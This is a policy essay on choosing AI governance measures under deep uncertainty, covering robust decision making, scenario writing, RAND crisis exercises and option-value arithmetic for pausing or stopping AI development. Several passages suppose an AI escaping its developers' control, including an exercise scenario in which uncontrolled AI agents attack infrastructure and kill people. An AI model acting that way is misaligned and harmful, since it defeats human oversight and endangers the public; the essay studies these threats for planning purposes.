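Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a reply to the charge that robust decision making relies on hidden probabilities. Some philosophers hold that vague evidence calls for a vague state of mind, which a whole set of probabilities describes better than any one of them. If no member of the set is the true one, analysts can measure how much of the set favours a policy without giving each member a probability of being right. But Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how many people this will persuade, and writers on robust decision making often call the odds "unknown", as if true ones existed. The reply also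 fails when analysts count futures instead of sets of odds, because exactly one future will happen, and Mogensen and Thorstad find the charge harder to answer in that case.

The charge is much weaker against the chart at the end of Robalino and Lempert's study, or against the inequality above. Both show which odds would favour which policy, and people can judge the odds for themselves.

Mogensen and Thorstad use an analogy to voting to explain why someone might choose a policy that is good enough in many futures over one that is best in many futures. In the analogy, each possible set of odds counts as one vote for the policy with the highest expected value under those odds. On the scores in the table, strict rules get 50% of the votes, capacity 47% and waiting 3%. If waiting drops out, capacity picks up its votes and the result is a tie, so a policy with almost no support can change the outcome,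 as a minor candidate can in an ordinary election. The risk is greater in policy analysis, because analysts can divide any policy into a dozen variants that split its vote. Approval voting avoids this problem by letting each voter support every acceptable candidate, and satisficing with a fixed pass mark works the same way.

The same argument counts against regret, which most users of the method prefer to a fixed pass mark. If waiting is removed from the list, the largest regret of strict rules falls from 40 to 30, tying them with capacity. So capacity wins under minimax regret in the table only because the list includes waiting, which loses under the same rule. Lempert and colleagues defend regret by arguing that leaders want choices that won't look foolish in hindsight beside the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that catastrophes are bad in absolute terms. An uninhabitable planet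 would be a catastrophe even if no policy could have prevented it, yet every policy would then have a regret of zero. For commitments meant to prevent the worst outcomes of AI, this is a good reason to use a fixed pass mark at least alongside regret. Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge that other voting methods, with no pass mark, may be better still.

*General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*, another philosophy paper, offers a way to reconcile the two sides by distinguishing what makes a decision right from the procedure people should use to reach it. Someone who believes the right acts are those with the best expected results may still look after their family better by acting out of love than by calculating. Similarly, expected value could be the correct standard while robust decision making is often the better procedure. A full probability model of a deeply uncertain problem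 costs more than most institutions can afford, and reputable consultants often refuse to build one because they can't make it reliable. Extra detail can also make forecasts worse, since a complicated model may fit noise in sparse data.

On this view, robust decision making is a shortcut, and the dispute over principles largely disappears. But there is little evidence that the shortcut leads to good decisions. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the method dates only from around 2000, while the policies it informs take decades to play out. Existing evaluations look at how decision-makers use and perceive the tools today. The frequent failure of conventional forecasting on such problems doesn't show that this alternative is better than any other. The case for using it on AI therefore rests mainly on arguments about what makes a choice sensible.

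### Choosing which futures to include

The choice of which futures to compare may determine which policy scores best. Suppose an analyst splits the slow and dispersed scenario into two, one with a long AI winter and one with steady progress, and keeps each policy's score the same in both. With equal weights on the five futures, capacity now averages 66 and strict rules 60, so the split has broken their tie without any new evidence about AI.

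Maximin and minimax regret ignore duplicates of this kind, but adding a single unusual future can change which policy maximin selects. Suppose the analyst adds the world that CFG left out, where powerful open models do little harm. If the invented scores in that world are 30 for strict rules, 85 for waiting and 70 for capacity, the worst case for strict rules drops to 30 and maximin favours capacity. A government that used maximin out of caution would then drop strict rules because of a world where open models do little harm.

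As a partial defence, users of robust decision making choose varied futures, include ones that each party to the dispute believes in, and search for counterexamples to their own conclusions. They can also test the simulation against the past. Robalino and Lempert kept only futures in which their simulation reproduced the previous fifty years of economic and energy history, but emissions in those futures still differed by up to a factor of ten by the middle of this century.

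A computer can search only the futures its model can represent. Lempert and colleagues accept that nobody can know in advance every factor that will matter, so they advise users to keep adding futures and strategies as they learn more.

A claim that a policy succeeds in 80% of futures means little, because the percentage depends on which futures the analyst listed. A finding that the policy fails when AI takeoff lasts less than a year is much more reliable, because adding more slow futures to the list would not change it. Governments should therefore ask analysts to identify the conditions under which a policy fails.

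### Why nobody has done this for AI policy

No one appears to have published a full analysis of this kind for AI policy, in which analysts simulate rival policies across many futures and search the results for the conditions under which each policy fails. Contributors to online forums on AI safety have sketched how it might work, usually with simulated companies, regulators and users that each follow their own rules, but these sketches are far from a working model. Some parts of such an analysis exist. CFG combined many conditions but judged the results by hand. The AI Futures Project runs many simulations of AI progress, but it built its model to forecast capabilities, not to compare laws or treaties.

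The largest obstacle is predicting what a policy would do. Engineers know how much a reservoir falls when a given amount of water leaves it, and they can check their models against a century of measurements. Nobody knows nearly as well how far a licensing law would reduce the misuse of AI, or how a rival state would respond to a limit on training. A model of the years after AGI would have no historical data to check against. Its builders could still use it to explore what follows from different assumptions, as Lempert and colleagues intend. But with so few facts to rule out assumptions, almost every policy might succeed under some and fail under others, and the analysis would not narrow the choice.

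AI policy also lacks an agreed measure of success. The Colorado planners could set critical levels of 3,500 feet for Lake Powell and 1,000 feet for Lake Mead. An AI policy might have to protect people from catastrophe, keep power accountable and spread the economic gains, and no gauge measures progress on any of these. Analysts can report the results for each goal separately, as users of the method often do, instead of combining them in one score, but the parties would still have to agree on what to count.

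Some of the best data is secret, such as the analysis of bottlenecks that Anthropic redacted from METR's report. Time is also short. The Colorado process took more than four years, and its draft ran to 1,600 pages by McNeece's count. If the AI Futures Project is right, an AI study that took as long would come out after the takeoff it was supposed to prepare for. The Colorado study also had a clear client, since the Secretary of the Interior has a legal duty to set the rules for the dams. Power over AI policy is spread among legislatures, agencies, companies and rival states, none of which can choose from the whole list of options.

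Experts could do a smaller analysis now by scoring a few policies in the four scenarios, publishing their reasons, and working out which disagreements change the choice. The scores would be rough, but critics could replace any number they disputed and see whether the choice changed.

Assumption-based planning, an older RAND method that feeds into robust decision making, takes even less work. Planners list the assumptions their plan depends on, then ask which could prove false during the plan's lifetime. For example, a law that requires developers to report large training runs assumes that officials will have time to act on a report, which is reasonable in a slow takeoff but doubtful in a fast one. Drafters can identify this problem in an afternoon, and they can learn more by writing out a few futures by hand and seeing how people behave in them.

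## What is learned by playing a policy out in advance?

A law or treaty can read well but depend on people doing things they have no authority, time or reason to do. A policy's supporters can check for this fairly easily, without a computer model, in two ways. They can write a detailed story in which the policy works and see where the story stops being believable, or they can put officials in a simulated crisis and see which measures they try to use.

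### Writing the story in which the policy works

The AI Futures Project calls the written method scenario scrutiny. Someone with a proposal tries to write a plausible account of how it would make the world better, asking at each step what happens next. The project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many plans for AGI fail this test.

Its most detailed example is liability law, which would make AI developers pay for the harm their systems cause. The example is set in 2027, in the group's own AI 2027 scenario. An American company called OpenBrain is using an AI system internally to speed up its research fiftyfold, without knowing whether the system is aligned. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. If OpenBrain continues, it may lose control of the AI, and if it shuts the system down, it gives up its lead. Suppose Congress had passed a strict liability law in 2026. The law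 might have prevented some risky public releases, but it is hard to write a next scene in which the law changes OpenBrain's decision. Nobody has been harmed yet, and after a real loss of control there might be no court left to award damages.

A supporter of liability can reject this story by arguing that if the main danger is criminals misusing AI, courts may well survive long enough to make developers pay. The researchers welcome that reply because it turns a vague dispute about liability into a specific one about which future is coming. In the two slow scenarios, injured people would have time to sue and insurers would have time to set prices, so liability could do a lot of good there, though it would do much less in a fast takeoff.

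The method also exposed a gap in the group's plan. They wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had AI that could outdo the best human programmers. While writing this, they realised that neither country could reliably check on the other, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. They went back to an earlier point in the story and added a crash programme to develop it, and they moved verification up their list of current priorities.

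Other proposals fail for simpler reasons. Retraining displaced workers helps only if AI can't soon do their new jobs too. Anyone who wants the United States to beat China to AGI has to decide what it should do with a year's lead. The options listed by the writer Gwern range from large-scale hacking to selling China a licence. Supporters of a treaty have to explain why countries that were racing the day before wouldn't look for a way out of it.

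To catch problems like the last one, the researchers ask whether everyone in the story has already done whatever best serves their interests. One reader objected that governments often don't behave this way, citing American tariffs and inconsistent export controls. The researchers allow characters to act against their own interests if the story explains why. They also accept that a believable story doesn't prove a policy is good. They compare such a story to the blueprint in a builder's bid, which a client should insist on seeing but which isn't enough to win the contract.

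A long scenario can still miss something important. In 2026 the group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which follows its recommended policy for over a decade and assumes that the government carries it out. In August, Kokotajlo told a Lawfare podcast that he might regret having almost nothing important happen inside the United States before it makes a deal with China. He thinks that serious domestic regulation would be easier to achieve than a deal and would make one more likely.

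### Does one vivid story mislead?

The obvious objection to scenario scrutiny is that a vivid story anchors its readers, who then plan for that future and neglect the others. The AI Futures Project calls this perhaps the biggest risk of the method. Psychologists have found that people rate events as more likely when they can easily imagine them, and someone who has just spent months writing a scenario can imagine it especially easily. Readers also can't tell from a story how confident its writer is in each part, because the writer can't easily say that the United States nationalises AGI "with 38% probability" and then continue the plot.

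The researchers reply that abstract proposals have as many gaps, but people don't notice them. Most people can support "democratic, multinational development of AGI" until someone has to write down which countries vote and on what. They see no reason to accept less detail in a plan for AGI than in a plan for an invasion, which generals wouldn't approve if it said only to land and head for the capital.

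This reply works well for finding faults but less well for choosing between policies. A pause that nobody can verify is a problem in almost any future with a treaty, even if the story that revealed the problem is unlikely. But the case against liability depends heavily on a race like the one in AI 2027, and a legislator who read only that story might drop a liability law that would work well if progress were slow. To avoid this, the group recommends writing several stories with different starting points, and it considers even a one-page story better than none. A drafter could write one page for each of the four scenarios, which would probably counter anchoring better than a warning at the top of a single long story.

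Even four stories have the problem that a single writer decides what everybody does. In an exercise, other people make those decisions.

### What officials did in simulated crises

The largest series of exercises is RAND's Infinite Potential. Girven, a member of the team that runs it, counted 52 sessions on nine crises by about October 2025. In each session, ten to sixteen people spend two hours playing the US president's senior national security advisers. They discuss a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future and recommend a response. Then they learn how events have developed, usually for the worse, and advise again. RAND had used this "Day After" format long before, including for the 1995 exercises on attacks against computer networks in its *Strategic Information Warfare*.

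Smith and colleagues ran the exercise about uncontrolled AI agents four times in 2025, with 50 players, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. The scenario begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players' responses clashed because an attack by China called for heading off a Chinese move in places like the Taiwan Strait, while an attack by a rogue AI called for asking China to help lock down networks. The players therefore also looked for robust policies, meaning steps worth taking whoever was to blame, such as protecting military communications, isolating suspect data centres and planning how to disable dangerous robots.

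The players found that they couldn't do much of what they wanted. They wanted to switch off the most vulnerable machines, but they didn't know which ones those were or how to coordinate with the companies that made and operated them, some of which were abroad. They used the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors to decide which infrastructure to protect first. It was one of the few prepared tools they used. All four groups wanted backup systems and a private channel to Beijing. Players in one group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the communications they would need to coordinate any response.

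In another exercise, which RAND ran six times, China launches a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year. An American company then announces that it has already done so and asks for government support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players struggled to judge whether such claims were true. Their advice depended on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage, though none of them could check this. Players who expected the advantage to last wanted a response so aggressive that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

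*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 participants. The crisis was a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Players debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people trying to get biological weapons. The capability they most wanted was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would also help against a natural pandemic.

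*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had funded and publicly backed the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting its own failure. The government also had to rely on the company's account of how dangerous the model was. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding.

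Then a competitor released the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards, and the government's leverage over FlowGPT's developer no longer helped. The second turn resembles a sudden move from a concentrated world to a dispersed one.

### A Canadian workshop and a board game

The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. About 30 people attended, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from industry. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) describes five futures for 2030, ranging from a stall in AI progress to a superintelligence that nobody controls. Participants discussed risks and possible responses in each but did not have to manage an unfolding crisis.

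Even the stall scenario worried participants, because they expected the spread of existing AI to change national security anyway. Their discussions of a single, controllable superintelligence exposed an assumption about who would own it. They saw no benefits if China owned it, and some called that the worst thing that could happen. They were less afraid of American control because the United States was Canada's ally. When someone asked what would happen if that changed, some could suggest only hoping to be on America's good side. A Canadian commitment that depended on American goodwill would be vulnerable to the same change.

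Participants complained that they had no early warning system and no agreed milestones for triggering a response. They also thought many protective measures would be useful in every future. One compared them to wheelchair ramps, which also help people with prams. But some of the recommendations are in tension. The workshop report recommends promoting AI adoption if progress stalls, but elsewhere it suggests limiting adoption in some areas so that people don't gradually lose their role in decisions.

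Intelligence Rising is a board game in which players compete to develop AI. There are usually four teams, representing governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI (Axios, *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, 2025). *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played from 2020 to 2024. Races between the teams were destabilising. Players often negotiated international agreements, which then came under strain, and cybersecurity and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. A full game takes four to five hours, while RAND's two-hour format leaves little time to see an early agreement break down. But the Intelligence Rising findings rest on what facilitators remembered over nearly four years, whereas RAND had someone taking notes in every session.

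### Where the exercises agree

Players in different countries, facing different crises, wanted similar things.

| What players wanted | Smith and colleagues, United States | Shamir and colleagues, Europe | Cass-Beggs and da Mota, Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of AI systems | Rapid analysis of models and of who launched an attack | Tests that don't rely on the developer | Open international monitoring of capabilities |
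| Rules for when to act | Rules of engagement for a new kind of threat | Agreed thresholds for a national crisis | Measurable milestones with planned responses |
| Links with companies | Arrangements for switching off vulnerable machines | A regular flow of information from developers | Incident reports, with protection for whistleblowers |
| Links with other countries | A private channel to China | Agreements that can take effect quickly | Information-sharing between rival powers |
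| Protection from attack | Backups for finance, food and health care | A review of how exposed vital systems are | Several layers of defence, and secure archives |

Players agreed most strongly that governments need to be able to assess AI systems themselves. They wanted this whether the doubtful claim came from a foreign government, a company asking for help or a developer the state had funded. This supports the earlier case for public testing bodies, but the exercises are not independent of one another. RAND helped design both the American and the European ones, using the same method, and most players came from similar professions.

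The lessons conflict on who should control AI. One participant in Ottawa noted that the riskiest futures were those in which the fewest people controlled superintelligence. In the European sessions, the crisis became harder to manage when a powerful model spread to everyone.

### What an exercise can't show

These exercises don't show how likely a crisis is, because the designers chose what would go wrong. Running a scenario 52 times would not make it more likely to happen. The number of groups that recommend a response isn't a forecast either, because real leaders may act differently. RAND asks its players for only light role-play and does not expect them to imitate actual office-holders. The players don't answer to voters, and nobody dies because of their decisions. In one of the four sessions on uncontrolled agents, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, not officials.

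RAND's scenarios also assume that technology and world politics have changed little from today, so they are a reasonable test of what a government could do early in a fast takeoff. They tell us much less about a slow and concentrated world, in which a government might have depended on a few firms for ten years before it tried to enforce a promise against them. Exercises with only government roles can also miss what others might do. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) combined interviews with observations from five exercises to study how businesses and civil society could fill some of the gaps in government action.

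The lists of missing measures also call for some caution. RAND's notetakers look for capabilities and plans that players wish they had, so almost any session will produce a list, and the players don't have to pay for the items on it. Wanting a measure also doesn't show that it would work. Some players who asked for shutdown switches in robots and vehicles doubted that the switches would work once an attacker had taken over the machine, and others raised civil rights concerns.

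A better test would compare groups given the measure with groups that lack it. Smith and colleagues plan something close to this for future sessions, in which players may be able to identify an attacker quickly or start with better-protected infrastructure. If players still can't agree on a response once they know who attacked, then faster attribution is worth less than the earlier players believed.

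## When is it worth keeping options open?

Officials in the crisis exercises asked for many things they might never use, such as a private channel to Beijing or a plan for isolating data centres. A government that pays for these is buying an option, which is the ability to take a step later without having to take it. In the 1970s, economists thinking about forests worked out how to calculate the value of such an option.

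### What an irreversible choice gives up

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to loggers. Loggers can still clear a preserved forest next year, but nobody can bring back a cleared one within a lifetime. If people will know more next year about what the forest is worth, preserving it has an extra value, which economists call option value, that a simple comparison of average benefits leaves out. The economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis, also in 1974.

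Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument with two periods. Let *B*<sub>1</sub>(0) and *B*<sub>1</sub>(1) be this year's benefits from preserving and from developing the land. Next year's benefits, *B*<sub>2</sub>(0, θ) and *B*<sub>2</sub>(1, θ), depend on an unknown θ that the owner learns at the start of that year. Developing now is worth, on average,

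*B*<sub>1</sub>(1) + E[*B*<sub>2</sub>(1, θ)],

where E means the average over everything θ could turn out to be. An owner who preserves the land can choose again after learning θ, so preserving is worth

*B*<sub>1</sub>(0) + E[max{*B*<sub>2</sub>(0, θ), *B*<sub>2</sub>(1, θ)}].

An analyst who forgets about learning picks next year's use today, from the averages, and values preservation at only

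*B*<sub>1</sub>(0) + max{E[*B*<sub>2</sub>(0, θ)], E[*B*<sub>2</sub>(1, θ)]}.

The option value is the gap between the two estimates for preserving:

E[max{*B*<sub>2</sub>(0, θ), *B*<sub>2</sub>(1, θ)}] − max{E[*B*<sub>2</sub>(0, θ)], E[*B*<sub>2</sub>(1, θ)]}.

The value of keeping an option open is never negative, because someone who chooses after seeing the facts can't do worse on average than someone who chose in advance. This value doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Fisher shows that it matches the value investment theorists give to a firm's right to postpone spending it could never recover. He admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, simply used averages in place of uncertain values anyway.

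*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) quotes Fisher's three conditions for option value. The costs and benefits must be uncertain, time must offer some prospect of reducing the uncertainty, and at least one of the choices must be irreversible. The second condition is easy to forget, but delay gains nothing if people will be just as ignorant afterwards, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out.

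Few studies have measured option value in practice, and they disagree about how much it matters. The OECD cites research on Costa Rican forests which found that option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what a forest is worth. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up an Iowa lake, the value of waiting a year to learn more was over 75% of what they would pay for the cleanup.

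### An example with AI

Suppose a government has to decide about a new kind of AI that has a 0.3 chance of being dangerous. If it is safe, building it yields 10. If it is dangerous, building it yields −40. A permanent ban yields 0. All of these numbers are only illustrative. Building with no means of stopping is worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−40) = −5,

so a government with only these two choices should ban it. Now suppose the government can pay 1 for the ability to stop, and that signs of danger will appear in time for it to use that ability. Then building is worth

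0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 − 1 = 6.

The option is worth 7 before subtracting its price, so the government should pay at most 7 for it. Unlike the forest's owner, who keeps the option by doing nothing, the government has to create its option, for example by training inspectors and passing a law. This option resembles one on Sunstein's list, the right to abandon a project at a fixed price if the worst happens.

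The warning might also come too late. Let *q* be the chance of that when the AI is dangerous. The value falls to

6 − 12*q*,

which reaches zero at *q* = 0.5. Beyond that point, the ban is better again. The same arithmetic applies if the warning arrives in time but stopping fails for some other reason, for instance because a developer in another country carries on.

Takeoff speed therefore matters as much as the chance of danger. The table shows what happens as late warnings become more likely. The last column gives the range of chances of danger for which building with the ability to stop is better than both a ban and building without that ability.

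| Chance that the warning comes too late | Value when the chance of danger is 30% | Chances of danger for which the ability to stop is the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2.5% to 90% |
| 0.25 | 3 | 3.3% to 45% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5% to 30% |
| 0.75 | −3 | 10% to 22.5% |
| Above 0.875 | Below −4.5 | None |

If warnings are reliable, the ability to stop AI development is worth maintaining whether someone puts the danger at 5% or 80%. This is roughly the situation in a slow takeoff, where people have years to notice that something is wrong. In a fast takeoff, the range of risk estimates that justify keeping this option shrinks from both ends until none do. People who think the danger is small should then go ahead and build, while those who think it is large should support a ban.

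A government can also reduce *q* directly. In this example, at a 30% chance of danger, cutting *q* by a tenth is worth 1.2, which is more than the cost of the ability to stop. Inspectors who are already inside a laboratory when takeoff begins could be worth more than an extra legal power.

### What waiting would teach

Unlike the permanent ban in the example, a pause that a government can lift keeps open the choice to build, and its value depends on what people learn during the pause.

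In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by waiting from learning by doing, because some dangers become visible only with time and others only when developers build something larger. Waiting delays the benefits, but building may create something that nobody can undo. In their model, a regulator oversees a developer who knows more than the regulator and is more willing to take risks than society is. The regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the developer may scale up in each period and changes as evidence arrives. Of the policies that achieve this result, it is the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. They leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it.

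They also think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, since continued scaling did no significant harm and taught people a great deal. That is a reasonable description of what happened but a weaker judgement on the letter, because continuing to scale may have been a bad gamble even though it turned out well.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines how much a laboratory would learn from a pause. Gan models a laboratory that must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and finish before a rival can overtake it. In his main scenario, the final model would carry about 57 times the permitted risk without any protection, so safety research has to halve the risk almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the laboratory devotes all its compute to safety research, for a total of about 17 months.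 The laboratory has 30 months, with 18 for a takeoff at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no schedule can meet both limits.

Nobody has measured that productivity. Gan bases his scenario on the AI Futures Project's judgements, so his figures illustrate how the parts fit together and shouldn't be used as forecasts. They do show that a year's pause could be worth a great deal or very little, depending on a number that a government would have to guess when it wrote the rule.

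Delay can also destroy options. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, notes that benefits often shrink gradually while people wait, and that some opportunities disappear. For example, a treaty that two countries would sign while neither is ahead may be impossible a year later.

### Radical optionality

The best-known attempt to build AI policy around option value is the April 2026 essay by Winter and Bullock, lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI. Their strategy, which they call "radical optionality", is for governments to avoid overregulating for now while quickly building the ability to regulate well if that proves necessary.

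The strategy depends on four assumptions. Transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, has a real chance of arriving within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, or how best to handle its benefits and risks. A civilian technology with large military uses will inevitably need some government oversight. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

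Winter and Bullock reject two better-known positions. The first is permissionless innovation, which they associate with the libertarian writer Adam Thierer. On this view, governments should enforce existing laws and help industry agree on voluntary standards, but do little else. Winter and Bullock think this position depends on an unstated doubt that AI will become very powerful, since hardly anyone would apply the same rule to nuclear weapons. They also expect that an unprepared government will regulate more harshly and less competently once it becomes alarmed.

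The second is the precautionary principle. Its strictest form forbids anything that might endanger the public until its developer proves it safe. Winter and Bullock reject this form because a ban can do more harm than the risk it prevents. They could accept the European Union's version, which weighs the costs of acting against the costs of not acting. They are less persuaded by the argument that even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs any finite benefit. They reply that AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, and that restrictions in democracies might not lower the overall risk if authoritarian states kept developing AI.

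Because they cannot clearly weigh the risks against the benefits, they rely on the observation that new technologies have usually helped society in the long run. This is a poor guide to the risk of extinction, because a society that had gone extinct could not have recorded it. They also warn, in the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026), that Europe may end up with precautionary rules that it lacks the expertise to enforce.

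Most of the measures Winter and Bullock recommend would reduce the chance of a late warning. Developers would send confidential reports on their most advanced models to a government office and publish less sensitive information, and auditors would later check both. Winter and Bullock argue that this is a very light burden. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have sent one email every few months, and none objected to the basic idea.

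They also want a federal law to protect employees who report serious dangers, even if their employer has broken no law. California's frontier AI law gives special protection only to employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks. As an example of a danger that breaks no law, they cite Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. A company that released a similar model without warning would probably have acted legally.

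To strengthen evaluation, they would give the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a permanent legal basis, a wider mandate and more money, since it now receives roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart does. They would also have the government write security standards for AI laboratories and make them a condition of grants and contracts, because delaying a model's release is no use once it has been stolen. They think hiring matters most, and want governments to employ more experts than current rules require so that some are available in an emergency.

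The strategy is radical because they would spend an "almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on it. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being useless, a 5% chance of helping with the most important invention in history repays the investment a thousand times over.

This argument works well enough for the spending proposed so far, since the $84 million a year that Watney estimates for a fully capable centre is tiny compared with the stakes. It works less well as a general rule. An option is worth buying only up to a certain price, and in the example that price falls from 7 to 1 as the chance of a late warning rises from zero to one half. Expertise and legislative time are also scarcer than money. Two agencies may want the same few hundred experts, and a legislature can pass only so many laws and can't use the 95% argument to decide which to pass first.

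### Riding out the arrival of AGI

A RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), applies similar thinking to military strategy. Frelinger and Mueller worry about an all-out race driven by the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain a huge and lasting advantage. They look to developments that stabilised the Cold War's nuclear rivalry, such as submarines that could survive a surprise attack and so weakened the case for launching one.

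The strategy is mainly to make the US AI industry and the systems around it more resilient, and to develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons. The United States would not try to win the AI race or slow it down. The aim is to avoid disaster however AGI arrives and to leave leaders with as many long-term choices as possible.

Both strategies avoid betting on a particular route to AGI, and neither restricts progress, but resilience depends less on warning. Reporting rules and evaluations help only if someone acts on what they reveal, whereas a backup power supply works even if an attack is a surprise. In the worked example, resilience would reduce the damage when a warning comes late, but not the chance of a late warning. If it cut the loss from 40 to 20, building without any means of stopping would be worth 1 instead of −5, before subtracting the cost of resilience. Resilience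 is therefore most valuable in the fast scenarios, where the ability to stop is least reliable.

The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* disputes comparisons between the AGI race and Cold War deterrence. If the first country to reach AGI wins almost permanently, each side has a reason to launch an unsafe system before the other does, and neither can count on surviving if it comes second. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy depends on making the winner's advantage smaller than people expect. This seems achievable while power is dispersed or progress is slow. In a fast and concentrated takeoff, a country might survive the first month and still have no way to catch up.

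### Does capacity amount to an option?

*Pilot Early, Commit Late (2026)*, a paper on how firms adopt AI, cites a test by Adner and Levinthal (2004) for whether a series of decisions contains an option. The option's holder needs a credible right to act, a limit on what it can lose, and a real decision to make later.

Radical optionality has trouble with the first of these, because the value in the example comes from the power to stop, while Winter and Bullock mostly recommend ways to find out whether stopping is necessary. They deliberately leave out wider emergency powers because they fear governments would abuse them. A government that followed their advice might learn that a model was dangerous and then have to ask the legislature for permission to act. By their count, the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

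The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar gap in a proposed federal framework. CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model before release, but it couldn't block one, and a developer could release its model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to evaluate every model on time.

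The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) discusses ways to control when companies develop AI above a given level of capability. The group believes the US government could already impose such controls with almost no preparation. If so, the government has the power but lacks the knowledge to use it well, and Winter and Bullock's measures would help provide that knowledge. If courts disagreed with the group, the measures would give the government early warning but little power to act on it.

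### Could governments misuse it?

The opposite worry is that the government will have too much power. Winter and Bullock describe the risk that regulators with new powers will imagine problems to use them on. They concede that they can't rule this out, but they think deliberately keeping regulators weak is short-sighted, and they rely on elected politicians to supervise the regulators. They also point out that a whistleblower law or a testing laboratory is hard to use against citizens.

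They take the concentration of power more seriously. In their view, the US government already appears to be misusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute. Yet a government might need the same powers in a real emergency, for example to cut a company out of defence supply chains or force it to change a dangerous model. They suggest requiring officials to use AI systems that refuse illegal orders, which would need reliable tests for such refusals.

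The strategy's reliance on political supervision is open to doubt. When Bullock (2026) restated the argument in July, one reader replied that a Supreme Court ruling the week before had put members of the Federal Trade Commission under the president's control. The reader argued that without independent agencies, it would be hard to build the expert staff the strategy needs. Supervision by elected politicians protects against officials who overreach on their own, but not against overreach that the politicians order.

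Speed also makes policy less democratic when agencies gain it by skipping public consultation. Winter and Bullock accept that governments have to balance speed against democracy, but they argue that an unprepared government is more likely to do something far less democratic, such as taking over AI development in a panic.

### Doing nothing for now is also a choice

The advice to avoid overregulation for now depends on having time to prepare. If AI outdoes the best human AI researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, much of the new government capacity will arrive after takeoff has begun. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation might stop being enough, and that governments would need actual rules if the danger were imminent. They don't explain how a half-built agency would write or enforce those rules.

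Unrestricted development can also close off options, for instance when a company publishes a model's weights or a government comes to depend on one supplier. Power can become entrenched in ways that later laws can't reverse. Winter and Bullock apply the same reasoning to regulations, warning that they are hard to remove once they exist.

Climate economists faced this problem earlier. Emissions stay in the atmosphere for centuries, but a power company can't recover what it has spent on cleaner plants. Sunstein quotes Fisher's conclusion that, in the abstract, it isn't clear whether irreversibility calls for acting sooner or waiting. Sunstein favoured acting on climate change because he judged the losses from warming to be larger. Option value is a reason to avoid the mistake that is harder to undo, but people disagree about which mistake that is for AI, so option value alone can't settle whether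 to act sooner or wait.

A reporting requirement closes almost no options, and a legislature would lose little by repealing it in a bad year for AI. A broad ban on state AI laws, which Winter and Bullock oppose until a federal policy exists, would close many. A temporary limit on the largest training runs falls between the two. It delays benefits, and the country that imposes it may lose its lead, but the country can lift it.

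### Firm limits or no new powers

Some people want limits immediately. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project's options for pacing include a pause and a cap on each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, for example 1% a month as judged by outside assessors. A reader of the project's post compared continued development to Russian roulette with everyone's lives. In the example, a ban is the right choice for someone who puts the chance of danger at 50% and the chance of a late warning at 75%, and paying for the ability to stop would lose 11.

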